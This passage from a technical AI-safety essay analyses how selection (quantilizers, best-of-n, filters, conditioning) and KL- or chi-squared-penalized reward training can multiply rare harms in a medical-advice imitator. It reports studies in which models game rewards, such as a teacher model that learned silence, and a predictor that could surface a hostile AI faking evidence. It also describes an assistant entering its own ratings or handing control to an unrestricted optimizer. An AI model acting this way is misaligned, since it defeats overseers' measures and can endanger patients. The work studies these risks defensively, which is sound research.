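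A second experiment shows which outputs the method can suppress. Three sources produced 64-bit strings, and one of them embedded a secret of 1 to 16 bits in every string. A string from an ordinary source matches a one-bit secret by chance about half the time, so the method hardly suppressed the secret. For a 16-bit secret, the chance is about one in 65,000, and the method suppressed the secret much more strongly. Similarly, consensus sampling can block a lethal dose only if the safe models rarely recommend one.

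A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a version of the method that flips a coin when every candidate is rejected and, half the time, returns one of them instead of abstaining. This gives more answers, but it can be dangerous after a saboteur's cue. In the earlier example with two models and R = 10, one model gave a lethal dose 99.9% of the time after the cue. All ten candidates would then be lethal in about one in 1,000 uses of the cue, and the method would return one of them in half of those cases. The patient would receive the lethal dose at least once in about 2,000 uses, compared with at most once in 100,000 under the original method.

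Consensus sampling protects better against sabotage than against a hidden process that arises by itself in training. A saboteur may reach only one model, but whatever makes training favour a malign planner could affect every model trained similarly on similar data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that s of the models are safe needs its own justification. The health service could use models from different developers with different training methods, but the more the models differ, the less their answers are likely to overlap, and the more often patients would get no answer.

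## Selecting the best of the imitator's outputs

Consensus sampling discards drafts to make the answer safer, but operators more often discard them to make the answer better, as when the health service sends only the draft that a scoring program rates highest. The imitator's harm bound does not apply directly to the chosen draft. However, selection can raise the probability of a reply by only a limited factor, which the service can calculate from the selection rule alone, without knowing the scoring program's errors.

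To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each consultation is one question and one answer, so that choosing the reply settles the whole episode. (A system that selects at every reply of a long conversation incurs the factor each time.)

### Picking at random from the top fraction

Taylor's quantilizer ranks the possible replies by a stated utility, such as the rating a patient is likely to give. It then samples at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution. With the pharmacists as the base, its probabilities are:

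- above the cut-off, Q(a) = dem(a)/q
- at the cut-off, Q(a) = whatever probability is left over
- below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0

In the paracetamol example, suppose parents rate an immediate answer highest and a referral to a doctor lowest. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 answers from the child's age with probability 0.5, double the pharmacists' 0.25. It asks for the weight the other half of the time and never refers anyone. With q = 1, it would copy the pharmacists perfectly. As q approaches zero, it always gives the top-rated reply among those the pharmacists ever give.

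No reply ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Taylor's bound on average cost follows in one line, for any cost c that is never negative:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ dem(a)c(a)/q = E_dem[c]/q

MIRI notes that a 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. For a harm event the bound is h ≤ p/q, so a 0.1-quantilizer of the pharmacists gives a dangerous answer at most once in 100,000 consultations. It reaches that rate if every dangerous answer ranks in the top tenth.

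Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves higher average utility under the same guarantee, which is that the system's average cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost. Suppose a system gives some reply a* a probability above dem(a*)/q. Let the cost be 1/dem(a*) for that reply and zero for all others. The base distribution's average cost is then exactly 1, and the system's is above 1/q, which violates the guarantee. Every reply a must therefore have a probability of at most dem(a)/q. Average utility is highest under these limits when the best reply gets its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

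The proof assumes that nothing is known about the cost except that it is never negative. A service that already knows which doses are lethal can do better by blocking them.

It still has to choose q. If hidden effects can only cause losses and the pharmacists' average loss is C, the service can count on an average true value of at least

E_Q[U] − C/q

Suppose the pharmacists' replies score 5 on average, their best tenth scores 8 and their best hundredth scores 9, while C is 0.05 on the same scale. The guaranteed values are 4.95 for plain imitation, 7.5 for q = 0.1 and 4 for q = 0.01. The guarantee is therefore best at q = 0.1, but the service sees only the scores, which keep rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem for quantilizers in general: the designer can adjust a setting that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly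 suddenly. It also raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error, C, that should govern the setting. The service can use the methods for bounding p if the harms can be counted, but for harms nobody has listed it must again trust that the pharmacists are good teachers.

The gain can also be small. If pharmacists give the same adequate reply 99% of the time and a better one 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer gives the better one only 10% of the time.

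### Best-of-n, filters and conditions

Engineers rarely compute the top fraction of a distribution exactly. They draw a number of samples and choose among them, and the ratio argument covers this too. Suppose the assistant writes n drafts and sends one picked at random from the m with the highest scores. The expected number of harmful drafts is n times the base distribution's harm rate, and each draft has at most a 1/m chance of being sent. So

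h ≤ (n/m) × p

Picking from the top 10 of 100 drafts gives a factor of 10, the same as a 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-n sampling keeps only the top draft (m = 1), so its factor is n.

For best-of-n, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact ratio for each reply. If F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the reply, and no two replies score alike, the ratio is

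n × F^(n−1)

With n = 16, the top-scoring reply becomes 16 times as likely, while a reply in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only replies in roughly the top 17% become more likely. Selection therefore makes the assistant more dangerous only if the scoring program ranks dangerous answers near the top, and a program that reliably gives them low scores makes it much safer. The service can partly check this by scoring known dangerous answers, though this again covers only the ones somebody thought of.

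Much of the literature describes best-of-n by its KL divergence instead. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives two figures for it:

- the selected reply beats an ordinary draft with probability n/(n + 1)
- the KL divergence from the base distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n

It concludes that best-of-n is essentially optimal, because no policy with the same KL divergence has a win rate more than about one percentage point higher. With n = 16, the win rate is 94% and the divergence is 1.84 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 wins 97% of the time with the same maximum ratio of 16, but its divergence is 2.77 nats. Which method is optimal therefore depends on whether the KL divergence or the maximum ratio is limited. For a rare harm, the limit should be on the maximum ratio. Best-of-16's maximum ratio ensures that a one-in-a-million harm rises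 to at most 16 in a million, whereas its KL divergence alone would allow the probability to reach 16.5%.

The KL formula can also overestimate the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples in which the true divergence levels off as n grows. This happens when the base distribution often produces the top-scoring reply. If it does so 30% of the time, a policy that always gives that reply has a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, from the base distribution.

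A filter that discards drafts until one passes a test has a factor of its own. If a share Z of the drafts passes, the probability of each passing reply rises from dem(a) to dem(a)/Z, so

h ≤ p/Z

Conditioning on an outcome is the same operation as selecting among outputs. If one in 100 consultations ends with a thank-you note, a service that samples only from those consultations can make a given output up to 100 times as likely.

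Here Z has to be the pass rate for the specific message. A filter that passes half of all drafts might pass only one in 10,000 for some unusual message, and for that message the factor is 10,000. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because n is the same for every message. Stopping the filter after R drafts, even if none has passed, gives the same protection. The chance that any of R drafts is harmful is at most Rp, so the factor is at most R, however rarely drafts pass.

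The number of drafts that a filter needs is also related to the choice of divergence. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) studies how many samples from one distribution are needed to imitate another by accepting some and rejecting the rest. If the largest probability ratio is M, each sample passes with probability 1/M. When M is infinite, approximate sampling may still be possible, but not if the only known bound is on a divergence whose penalty grows at most linearly with the ratio. Total variation, squared Hellinger distance and KL(dem‖im) are all such divergences, and they are also the three measures that bound a rare harm only by adding to p.

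### Several selections in a row

Suppose the service samples from consultations that earned a thank-you note, keeps the most readable tenth of the replies, and sends the best of sixteen as rated for helpfulness. Each step can multiply the probability of a reply by its own factor:

100 × 10 × 16 = 16,000

A one-in-a-million harm could then occur in 1.6% of consultations. Three mild-looking steps are enough to cause this, and different teams may have added them without knowing about each other.

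The bound is realistic if the three steps favour the same bad reply. A short, friendly message claiming that a double dose works faster could earn thanks, read well and look helpful. If all the dangerous answers are like this, the rate rises to one in 10,000 after the first step, one in 1,000 after the second and 1.59% after the third. If the steps select replies in a way unrelated to harm, the rate stays at one in a million. The service's rate will usually be somewhere in between, and claiming the lower figure requires evidence about how the service scores dangerous answers.

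### Selecting from a learned copy

All of these factors apply to whatever distribution the drafts come from, and the health service's drafts come from its assistant, not from its pharmacists. If the assistant's own harm rate is at most p plus some learning error, then

h ≤ (p + learning error)/q

With a million recorded consultations, the upper bound on the assistant's rate of dangerous answers was 2.3 in 10,000. Best-of-16 multiplies that bound by 16, raising it to 3.7 in 1,000, about 3,700 times the pharmacists' rate. Multiplying the pharmacists' own rate by 16 would have given 16 in a million. Nearly all of the difference comes from also multiplying the learning error, which was already by far the larger part of the bound.

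This is a worst case, but selection makes it more plausible because it increases the rate of copying errors that score well, whereas ordinary sampling leaves their rate unchanged. Suppose the assistant recommends a withdrawn medicine 1% of the time, and the scoring program gives that recommendation the highest score because it sounds confident. Best-of-16 then sends the recommendation in 15% of consultations.

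To find how small the error must be, let H be the highest harm rate the service will accept after selection. The assistant's own rate must then be at most qH. With squared Hellinger distance d, this requires

d ≤ (√(qH) − √p)² / 2

and log-loss cloning achieves it with about

n = 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / (√(qH) − √p)²

recorded consultations. Suppose the service accepts one dangerous answer in 10,000 and ln(|Π|/δ) is again 100. Without selection it needs about 2.5 million consultations. With best-of-16 it needs 89 million, or 36 times as many. The formula also sets a limit that no amount of data can lift, since qH must be greater than p. With p at one in a million, even a perfect copy could support at most best-of-100.

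The assistant that stops when its plausible models disagree does much better here. Its bound was p + α/w. Sixteen drafts multiply only the first term, because the second is a chance of failure that applies once to the whole record:

h ≤ 16p + α/w

which is 16.1 in a million if α/w is one in ten million. (This is a derivation from the earlier bound, not a published theorem.)

Selection can also come before learning. The service could keep only the best-rated tenth of the recorded replies to each kind of question and train on those. The demonstrator is then the quantilized pharmacists, whose harm rate is at most p/q, and the record is smaller by the same factor, so the limit on squared Hellinger distance rises to d/q. Putting both into the bound gives

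(√(p/q) + √(2d/q))² = (1/q) × (√p + √(2d))²

which is exactly the bound for learning first and selecting afterwards. The order makes no difference to the guarantee, provided that the quantilized policy is also among the candidates.

### Early tests on games

Carey tested this second order in 2019, on three simulated tasks. In each, he gave the learner a stated reward that differed from the true one:

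| Task | Recorded runs | Stated reward | How a pure optimizer exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were networks trained by behaviour cloning on the best-scoring fraction q of the runs, with q as low as 0.01. They beat the optimizer on the true reward in all three tasks. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

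The quantilizer guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the only task where the hidden part of the reward could never be positive. In Hopper the hidden part had no limit in either direction, so there was no guarantee. Quantilizing still helped there, because leaning forward happened to go with good hopping in the human runs.

Carey suggests that practice may fall short of the theorems because the learner sees only samples from the base distribution and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. The dataset sizes illustrate both problems, since one hundredth of the runs is about 38 for Hopper but only about four for Video Pinball. Five training runs per setting are too few to provide evidence about rare harms. The results do show that selection and a good stated reward can work together even when the proof's conditions aren't met, and that meeting those conditions doesn't ensure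 a benefit.

### When the score is wrong in rare places

Later research has mostly studied best-of-n, which developers use widely, and has asked how much selection a flawed score can bear. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the score has a root-mean-square error of ε on ordinary drafts. Best-of-N makes no draft more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected replies is at most Nε², and the average error is at most

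√N × ε

If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.04 for N = 16. At N = 10,000 the limit reaches 1, and the score may be worthless. Huang and colleagues prove that the true quality can fall this way, up to logarithmic factors. Drawing more drafts helps at first, because they are more likely to include a good reply, but later hurts, because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that when a score is judged by comparing pairs of replies, its error rate can also grow by the same factor, N.

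Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalize chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. The policy they aim for gives each reply the probability

base(a) × max(0, (score(a) − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a fixed β, its guarantee does not get worse however many drafts the system draws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N became more accurate and then less accurate as N grew, while their method levelled off.

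They were concerned with average quality, but their policy also limits rare harm. If scores run from 0 to 1, λ cannot be below −β, so the ratio is never above 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, no reply becomes more than 11 times as likely, and a perfect copy of the pharmacists would cause harm at most 11 times in a million. A KL penalty of the same strength, the usual choice in reward training, can allow a ratio of up to e^10, or about 22,000. (Their definition of chi-squared includes a factor of one half, so anyone comparing limits has to convert.)

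Other remedies weaken the selection or adjust the score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) chooses among n drafts at random, favouring those with higher scores by an adjustable amount. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection must lower the true quality, and offers a way to tune the strength. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of replies that look unlike the model's typical ones, because scores are least reliable for those replies. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same overrating in robotics, where selection increasingly favours actions with overly optimistic predicted scores as n grows.

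These methods may well reduce harm in practice, but they do not improve the worst case much. Any rule that sends one of n drafts can still multiply the probability of harm by up to n, and softening the selection lowers this bound only if it caps the probability of choosing any single draft.

### Selection counted in bits

Some critics argue that the quantilizer is not a new idea, because it performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. If a program lists samples from the base distribution in a fixed order, about one sample in 1/q ranks in the top fraction q. An optimizer that can name a position among the first few multiples of 1/q can therefore find such a sample, and naming it takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that fits in a given number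 of bits has a fair share of the probability, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will pick something at least as good. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful system by limiting its output and had mostly found this unsatisfactory, so the critics conclude that quantilizers fail too.

The argument is right about performance, but the guarantee concerns harm. An optimizer that can send any short message might send "Take twenty tablets" every time. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 that samples from the pharmacists' replies sends it at most 1,024 times as often as the pharmacists do. The second half of the argument also needs a base distribution that favours short descriptions, and the distribution of pharmacists' replies doesn't.

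The two systems are the same if the optimizer's ten bits pick one of 1,024 drafts that the pharmacists' policy wrote. This is best-of-1,024 sampling, with a factor of 1,024. All the protection then comes from the list of drafts, and the small number of bits only limits how much of that protection the optimizer can remove.

Selection can be counted in bits, where each bit doubles the upper bound on a harm's probability. Best-of-16 uses 4 bits, and the three selections with a combined factor of 16,000 use about 14. About 20 doublings raise a one-in-a-million probability to 1, so once the selections add up to 20 bits, the bound permits that harm in every consultation. The critics are right that this is a small allowance for a system meant to do things no pharmacist could.

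### Limiting only the costs a learner can detect

A very selective quantilizer is also hard to run. If q is one in a billion, the service would have to draw about a billion drafts to find one good enough. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. This is true when sampling is too slow and the system has to search for good replies directly.

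Taylor's bound covers every possible cost function, including ones that no feasible computation could recognize. Paul Christiano proposed relaxing the guarantee to cover only cost functions that an efficient learner could learn. The service would train two systems together. The first searches for high-scoring replies. The second searches for any feature that appears much more often in those replies than in the pharmacists', and the first is penalized for each feature the second finds. This resembles existing methods of learning from demonstrations, so engineers could start testing it immediately.

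However, the guarantee now depends on the second system's skill. An ordinary quantilizer limits the probability of every reply, so it limits the harm even from an undiscovered interaction between two medicines. Under Christiano's version, a reply that triggers the interaction could become common without the second system detecting anything wrong. Rare harms are also hard to detect, because the second system would need thousands of the pharmacists' consultations just to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a thousand. The proposal seems reasonable only for catching large, recognizable departures.

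### Handing the decision to something else

A system that only tries to do well enough might build a full optimizer to do the work for it, since that would be effective. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. For example, if pharmacists would connect the text line to an unrestricted optimizer once in a million consultations, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most ten times as often, or once in 100,000.

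*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own selection rule when it improves itself or builds a successor. The bound only partly addresses this problem. It covers the decision to hand over to a successor, and counts whatever the successor does as a consequence of that decision. But if the base distribution includes people who routinely write and install software, handing over is no longer rare, and a bound of 1/q times its probability gives no protection.

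### Rare success and its causes

Another worry about conditioning on a very good outcome is that the best explanation for it may not be the one the operator had in mind. Hubinger and several colleagues discuss this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), where they consider asking a text-predicting model for the work that excellent human researchers would produce. They give the example of requesting an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 such a game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine.

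The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Suppose one consultation in 100,000 in the health service's record comes from a sales bot that somebody managed to connect to the line, and the bot also writes its own ecstatic thank-you notes. Pharmacists earn such a note once in a million consultations. If the service asks a perfect copy of this record for a consultation that ends in an ecstatic note, the chance that the bot wrote the answer is

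(1/100,000) / (1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000) = 10/11

or 91%. Notes of this kind end about 11 consultations in a million, so the factor 1/Z is about 91,000, and the bot's share has grown by exactly that factor. In this case the ratio bound is no exaggeration.

Hubinger and colleagues have a more dangerous cause in mind, an AI system with hostile aims that could fake whatever evidence the operator asks for. If the predictor gives some probability b to such a system already existing, then any condition less likely than b will tend to bring out the predictor's guess at what the hostile system would write. They consider several ways round this:

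- The operator can add conditions that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster at chip factories. These lower the chance of a hostile system appearing later, but not the chance that one exists already.
- Training only on older text lowers b itself, at the cost of much useful data.
- Splitting a task into parts that people could plausibly have done keeps each condition fairly likely. But feeding one result into the next request makes the combined condition improbable again, and if each run has an independent risk r, the operator should expect a bad one after about 1/r runs.
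- The operator can ask for less, and accept that a request for anything beyond what people would probably produce is unsafe.

The reasoning is sound for a perfect predictor, but real language models are imperfect, and writing a condition into a model's prompt is not the same as filtering its outputs. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. They got what looked like a real attempt only by presenting the document as a technical report from a named research group, and even then they could not tell whether it was the model's best. A prompt can also put the model in a situation that was rare in its training data, where its imitation error may be far above average.

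The last of the four replies is the easiest to apply because it requires no theory of what the model believes. The service should keep Z well above the rate of any cause its operators worry about. If it asks only for the best tenth of consultations and filters its outputs exactly, the sales bot can write at most one answer in 10,000.

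## Training the imitator further for reward

Selecting among drafts leaves the imitator unchanged. Developers usually also adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. When the scores come from a model of people's judgements, they call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The health service might train a reward model to predict how patients will rate each reply, then train the assistant to earn high predicted ratings.

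Nothing in those ratings keeps the assistant close to the pharmacists. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which here is the imitator. In the usual combination, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(final‖imitator)

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. As with selection, suppose that each consultation is one question and one answer.

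### How much more likely a reply can become

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Let im(a) be the imitator's probability for reply a and r(a) the reward for that reply, and define

best(a) = im(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(best(a)/im(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it, for any final policy, into

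β ln Z − β × KL(final‖best)

Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence in the second term is zero only when the final policy equals best(a). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes best(a) as the starting policy tilted towards high-reward responses.

Z is the imitator's average of e^(r/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no reply becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.05, that factor is e^20, or about 485 million. Multiplying the pharmacists' harm rate by 485 million gives a number far above 1, so the bound doesn't limit the harm rate, even if the imitator copied the pharmacists perfectly.

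A reply can get close to that factor only if ordinary replies score near 0. Suppose instead that every ordinary reply scores 0.5 and a dangerous reply scores 1, and that a perfect copy gives the dangerous reply once in a million consultations. The trained assistant gives it in 2.2% of consultations. With β at 0.1, the rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. To guarantee a factor of at most ten whatever scores the reward model gives, the service would have to set β to at least 0.43, which would also limit every good reply to ten times its original probability.

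The total divergence can be large too. Copying the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, so the best policy's penalty is never larger than its gain in reward, which is at most 1. Its KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most 1/β, or 20 nats. This limit gives no protection, since 13.8 nats is enough for a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the imitator to occur in every consultation.

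The formula gives complete protection against anything the imitator never does, because zero times any factor is zero. A perfect copy of pharmacists who never recommend a withdrawn medicine would still never recommend one after further training, whatever the value of β. But language models normally give every possible reply some probability, however small, so the service can't rely on this in practice.

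### A cheap switch after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit can be weak in a way that does not depend on the demonstrator at all. Their imitator is a Bayesian one that considers every program that computes a policy and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. Trusted people chose the early actions in its history. The proof picks some simple event E that has never happened, such as the launch of a new medicine, and proceeds as follows:

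1. Take any candidate program and write a rival that copies it until E happens. After E, the rival searches for a policy whose expected utility is above some target v, and follows that policy.
2. The rival's extra code has to describe E, the utility function, the target and the search. If this takes Δ bits, the rival's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. That ratio stays the same until E happens, because the two programs make identical predictions.
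4. Every candidate has a rival like this, so when E happens the rivals together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. From then on they all follow the same high-utility policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it.

The probability ratio between the high-utility policy and the imitator is then at most 2^Δ over the whole of the system's remaining life, so

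KL(high-utility policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats

The target v can be any value below the best achievable utility. A system trained for reward with a budget of Δ ln 2 nats can therefore do nearly as well as one with no limit, even if the trusted people would never behave that way. It can also wait until E occurs with its whole budget intact, because copying the imitator uses none of it.

The published theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms and Δ = 20 bits, the proof gives a bound of 13.9 nats and the printed formula gives 28.9. The printed bound is still true, but it is about twice as loose as necessary. With base 2 logarithms, both give Δ bits.

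How worrying this is for a real budget depends on Δ, which nobody has calculated. Cohen and colleagues describe its fixed part as small: a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. The target's contribution is harder to judge, because the number the program needs is v multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to the entire history. We can choose v to make that product simple, though this may reduce utility. If Δ were 500 bits, the theorem would apply only to budgets above 347 nats and would leave open whether a budget of 20 nats is safe.

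The theorem also doesn't show that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from earlier work, which argues that to ensure high reward forever, a system would have to control anything that might interfere, including people. For example, an assistant trained on patient ratings might find a way to enter the ratings itself.

Collecting more data barely helps, because the length of the record does not appear in the bound. A longer record matters only because more simple events have already happened in it, and this raises the safe budget extremely slowly. The proof uses "T steps have passed" as the event. Writing down T takes roughly log₂ T bits, so a record a thousand times longer adds about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the safe budget. It adds far less if a round number is coming up, because round numbers have shorter descriptions.

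Real networks may give probability to a narrower range of actions than this imitator does. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to recordings of simulated robots, with each network predicting an average action and a spread around it. Away from the recorded situations, the spread collapsed almost to zero when it should have grown. The KL penalty for departing from such a network's predictions becomes enormous in unfamiliar situations. This gives a reward seeker much less freedom to deviate, but it ties the system to a guess that may be badly wrong. An infusion pump trained this way could be held to a poor flow rate for the kinds of patients the pharmacists never treated.

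### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model released in late 2023. The system they trained wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy for the KL limit. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

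A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the teacher never improved. The researchers therefore built a total limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the network itself.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so each further empty turn used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too little to ensure silence, but the teacher still used most of it to make silence more likely.

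GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens halved the budget per token, but silence was about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. This is good evidence that a service should measure divergence over the whole consultation, since behaviour can change completely even when the divergence per token is small.

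The experiment confirms that reward training can push a real predictive model into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that most of the penalty for this comes at the start. It doesn't test the rest of the theorem, because the researchers staged no unprecedented event and Mixtral is not an average over all programs. The claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple also remains unverified, because although silence probably earned close to the most reward available, that isn't why it was simple. A silent teacher is also unhelpful but far from catastrophic. The researchers did only seven training runs, and they discarded one because the teacher had learned too little.

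### A base that never exceeds the demonstrator

Their remedy is to change the policy from which the penalty measures divergence. In place of the Bayesian average, they use the asking imitator's minimum over its top set. Call this low(a). It is never above dem(a) while the true policy is in the top set, so

KL(final‖low) = Σ final(a) ln(final(a)/low(a)) ≥ Σ final(a) ln(final(a)/dem(a)) = KL(final‖dem)

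Any system within b nats of this base is therefore within b nats of the pharmacists. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality in general, but here a system's divergence from the pharmacists is never greater than its divergence from the imitator. A rival model whose predictions change only after an unprecedented event can't weaken this bound either, because adding a model to the top set can never raise the minimum.

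The drawback is that the system sometimes cannot act. If the models in the top set disagree completely, every action exceeds any finite budget, so the system must be allowed not to act. Cohen and colleagues suggest scoring an interrupted episode as zero, to encourage the system to act when its budget allows, and having it ask a person when the budget does not. They concede that barring radically inhuman behaviour may limit how capable the system becomes. An ensemble of networks might approximate the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

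Even a working version would limit rare harms only weakly, because it would still rely on KL divergence. To guarantee a harm rate at most ten times the pharmacists' one in a million, the budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats. The remedy is much stronger against things the pharmacists never do, because any finite budget excludes them. For accidents they do sometimes cause, the service would do better to cap the ratio of the assistant's probabilities to those of the same base at some number c. If the assistant stops when it cannot act, that gives h ≤ c × p + α/w, by the same reasoning as for best-of-16.

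### Reward errors with heavy tails

The factor e^(1/β) depended on rewards between 0 and 1, but many reward models have no such limits. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true utility plus an error and asked how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the imitator's rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite however strong the penalty, so there is no finite Z and no best policy.

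Suppose that a share 1/t³ of the imitator's replies score above t, for any t above 1. Moving 1% of the probability to replies that score above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15 and produces a KL divergence from the imitator of 0.15 nats. Moving only 0.01% to replies that score above 100,000 raises the average reward by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. By moving less and less probability to higher and higher scores, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as it likes. If the extreme scores are all error, the policy's true utility is no better than the imitator's.

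The theorem raises more concern about usefulness than about safety. If the high-scoring replies are dangerous, the first policy harms one patient in 100, while the second harms one in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the pharmacists' rate. The harm therefore decreases as the divergence does.

With light-tailed errors, a small divergence allows only a small rise in reward. If the error is also independent of the true utility, and that utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true utility grow without bound. However, Kwa and colleagues think the error is not independent in practice, and they show that a natural weaker assumption is not enough for this result.

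They also examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. If the imitator were trained to produce the search's best text 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original imitator would be about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, so this is moderate evidence about these two models and weaker evidence about others.

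A bounded reward, such as a five-star rating, removes the problem. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a bounded reward can misrepresent the goal, for example by giving a trading system no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Similarly, if a rude reply gets one star, a patient's death can't be rated any lower.

### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a weaker assumption about the reward. They require only that the stated reward and the true one have some positive correlation ρ in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

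true gain ≥ (stated gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the stated reward by 1.8 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.75. If it is 9, the guaranteed gain is zero.

They prefer chi-squared because it penalizes large ratios much more. When an action becomes 1,000 times as likely, its contribution to the KL average is ln 1,000, or 6.9, but its contribution to chi-squared is 999. (They penalize the square root of chi-squared, so the limit on the ratio from Huang and colleagues' penalty does not carry over directly.)

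Laidlaw and colleagues' second change, which matters for longer tasks, is to compare occupancy measures, the shares of time each policy spends in each combination of situation and action. RLHF usually compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, the stated reward favoured spending less on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy by the usual comparison, yet it let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

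They ran each method five times. These are the median true rewards in the diabetes simulation, in thousands, where higher is better:

| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

For a language model writing single replies, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, and the choice of divergence made little difference. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 for training with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties' scores is smaller than the spread across the KL runs.

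This theorem concerns average reward, which can rise even as a rare harm becomes much more common. A chi-squared of 4 allows a one-in-a-million harm to reach 0.2%, or 2,000 times the pharmacists' rate. The correlation can't be used to detect this either, because a harm that occurs once in a million consultations barely affects it unless the true reward counts that harm as an enormous loss.

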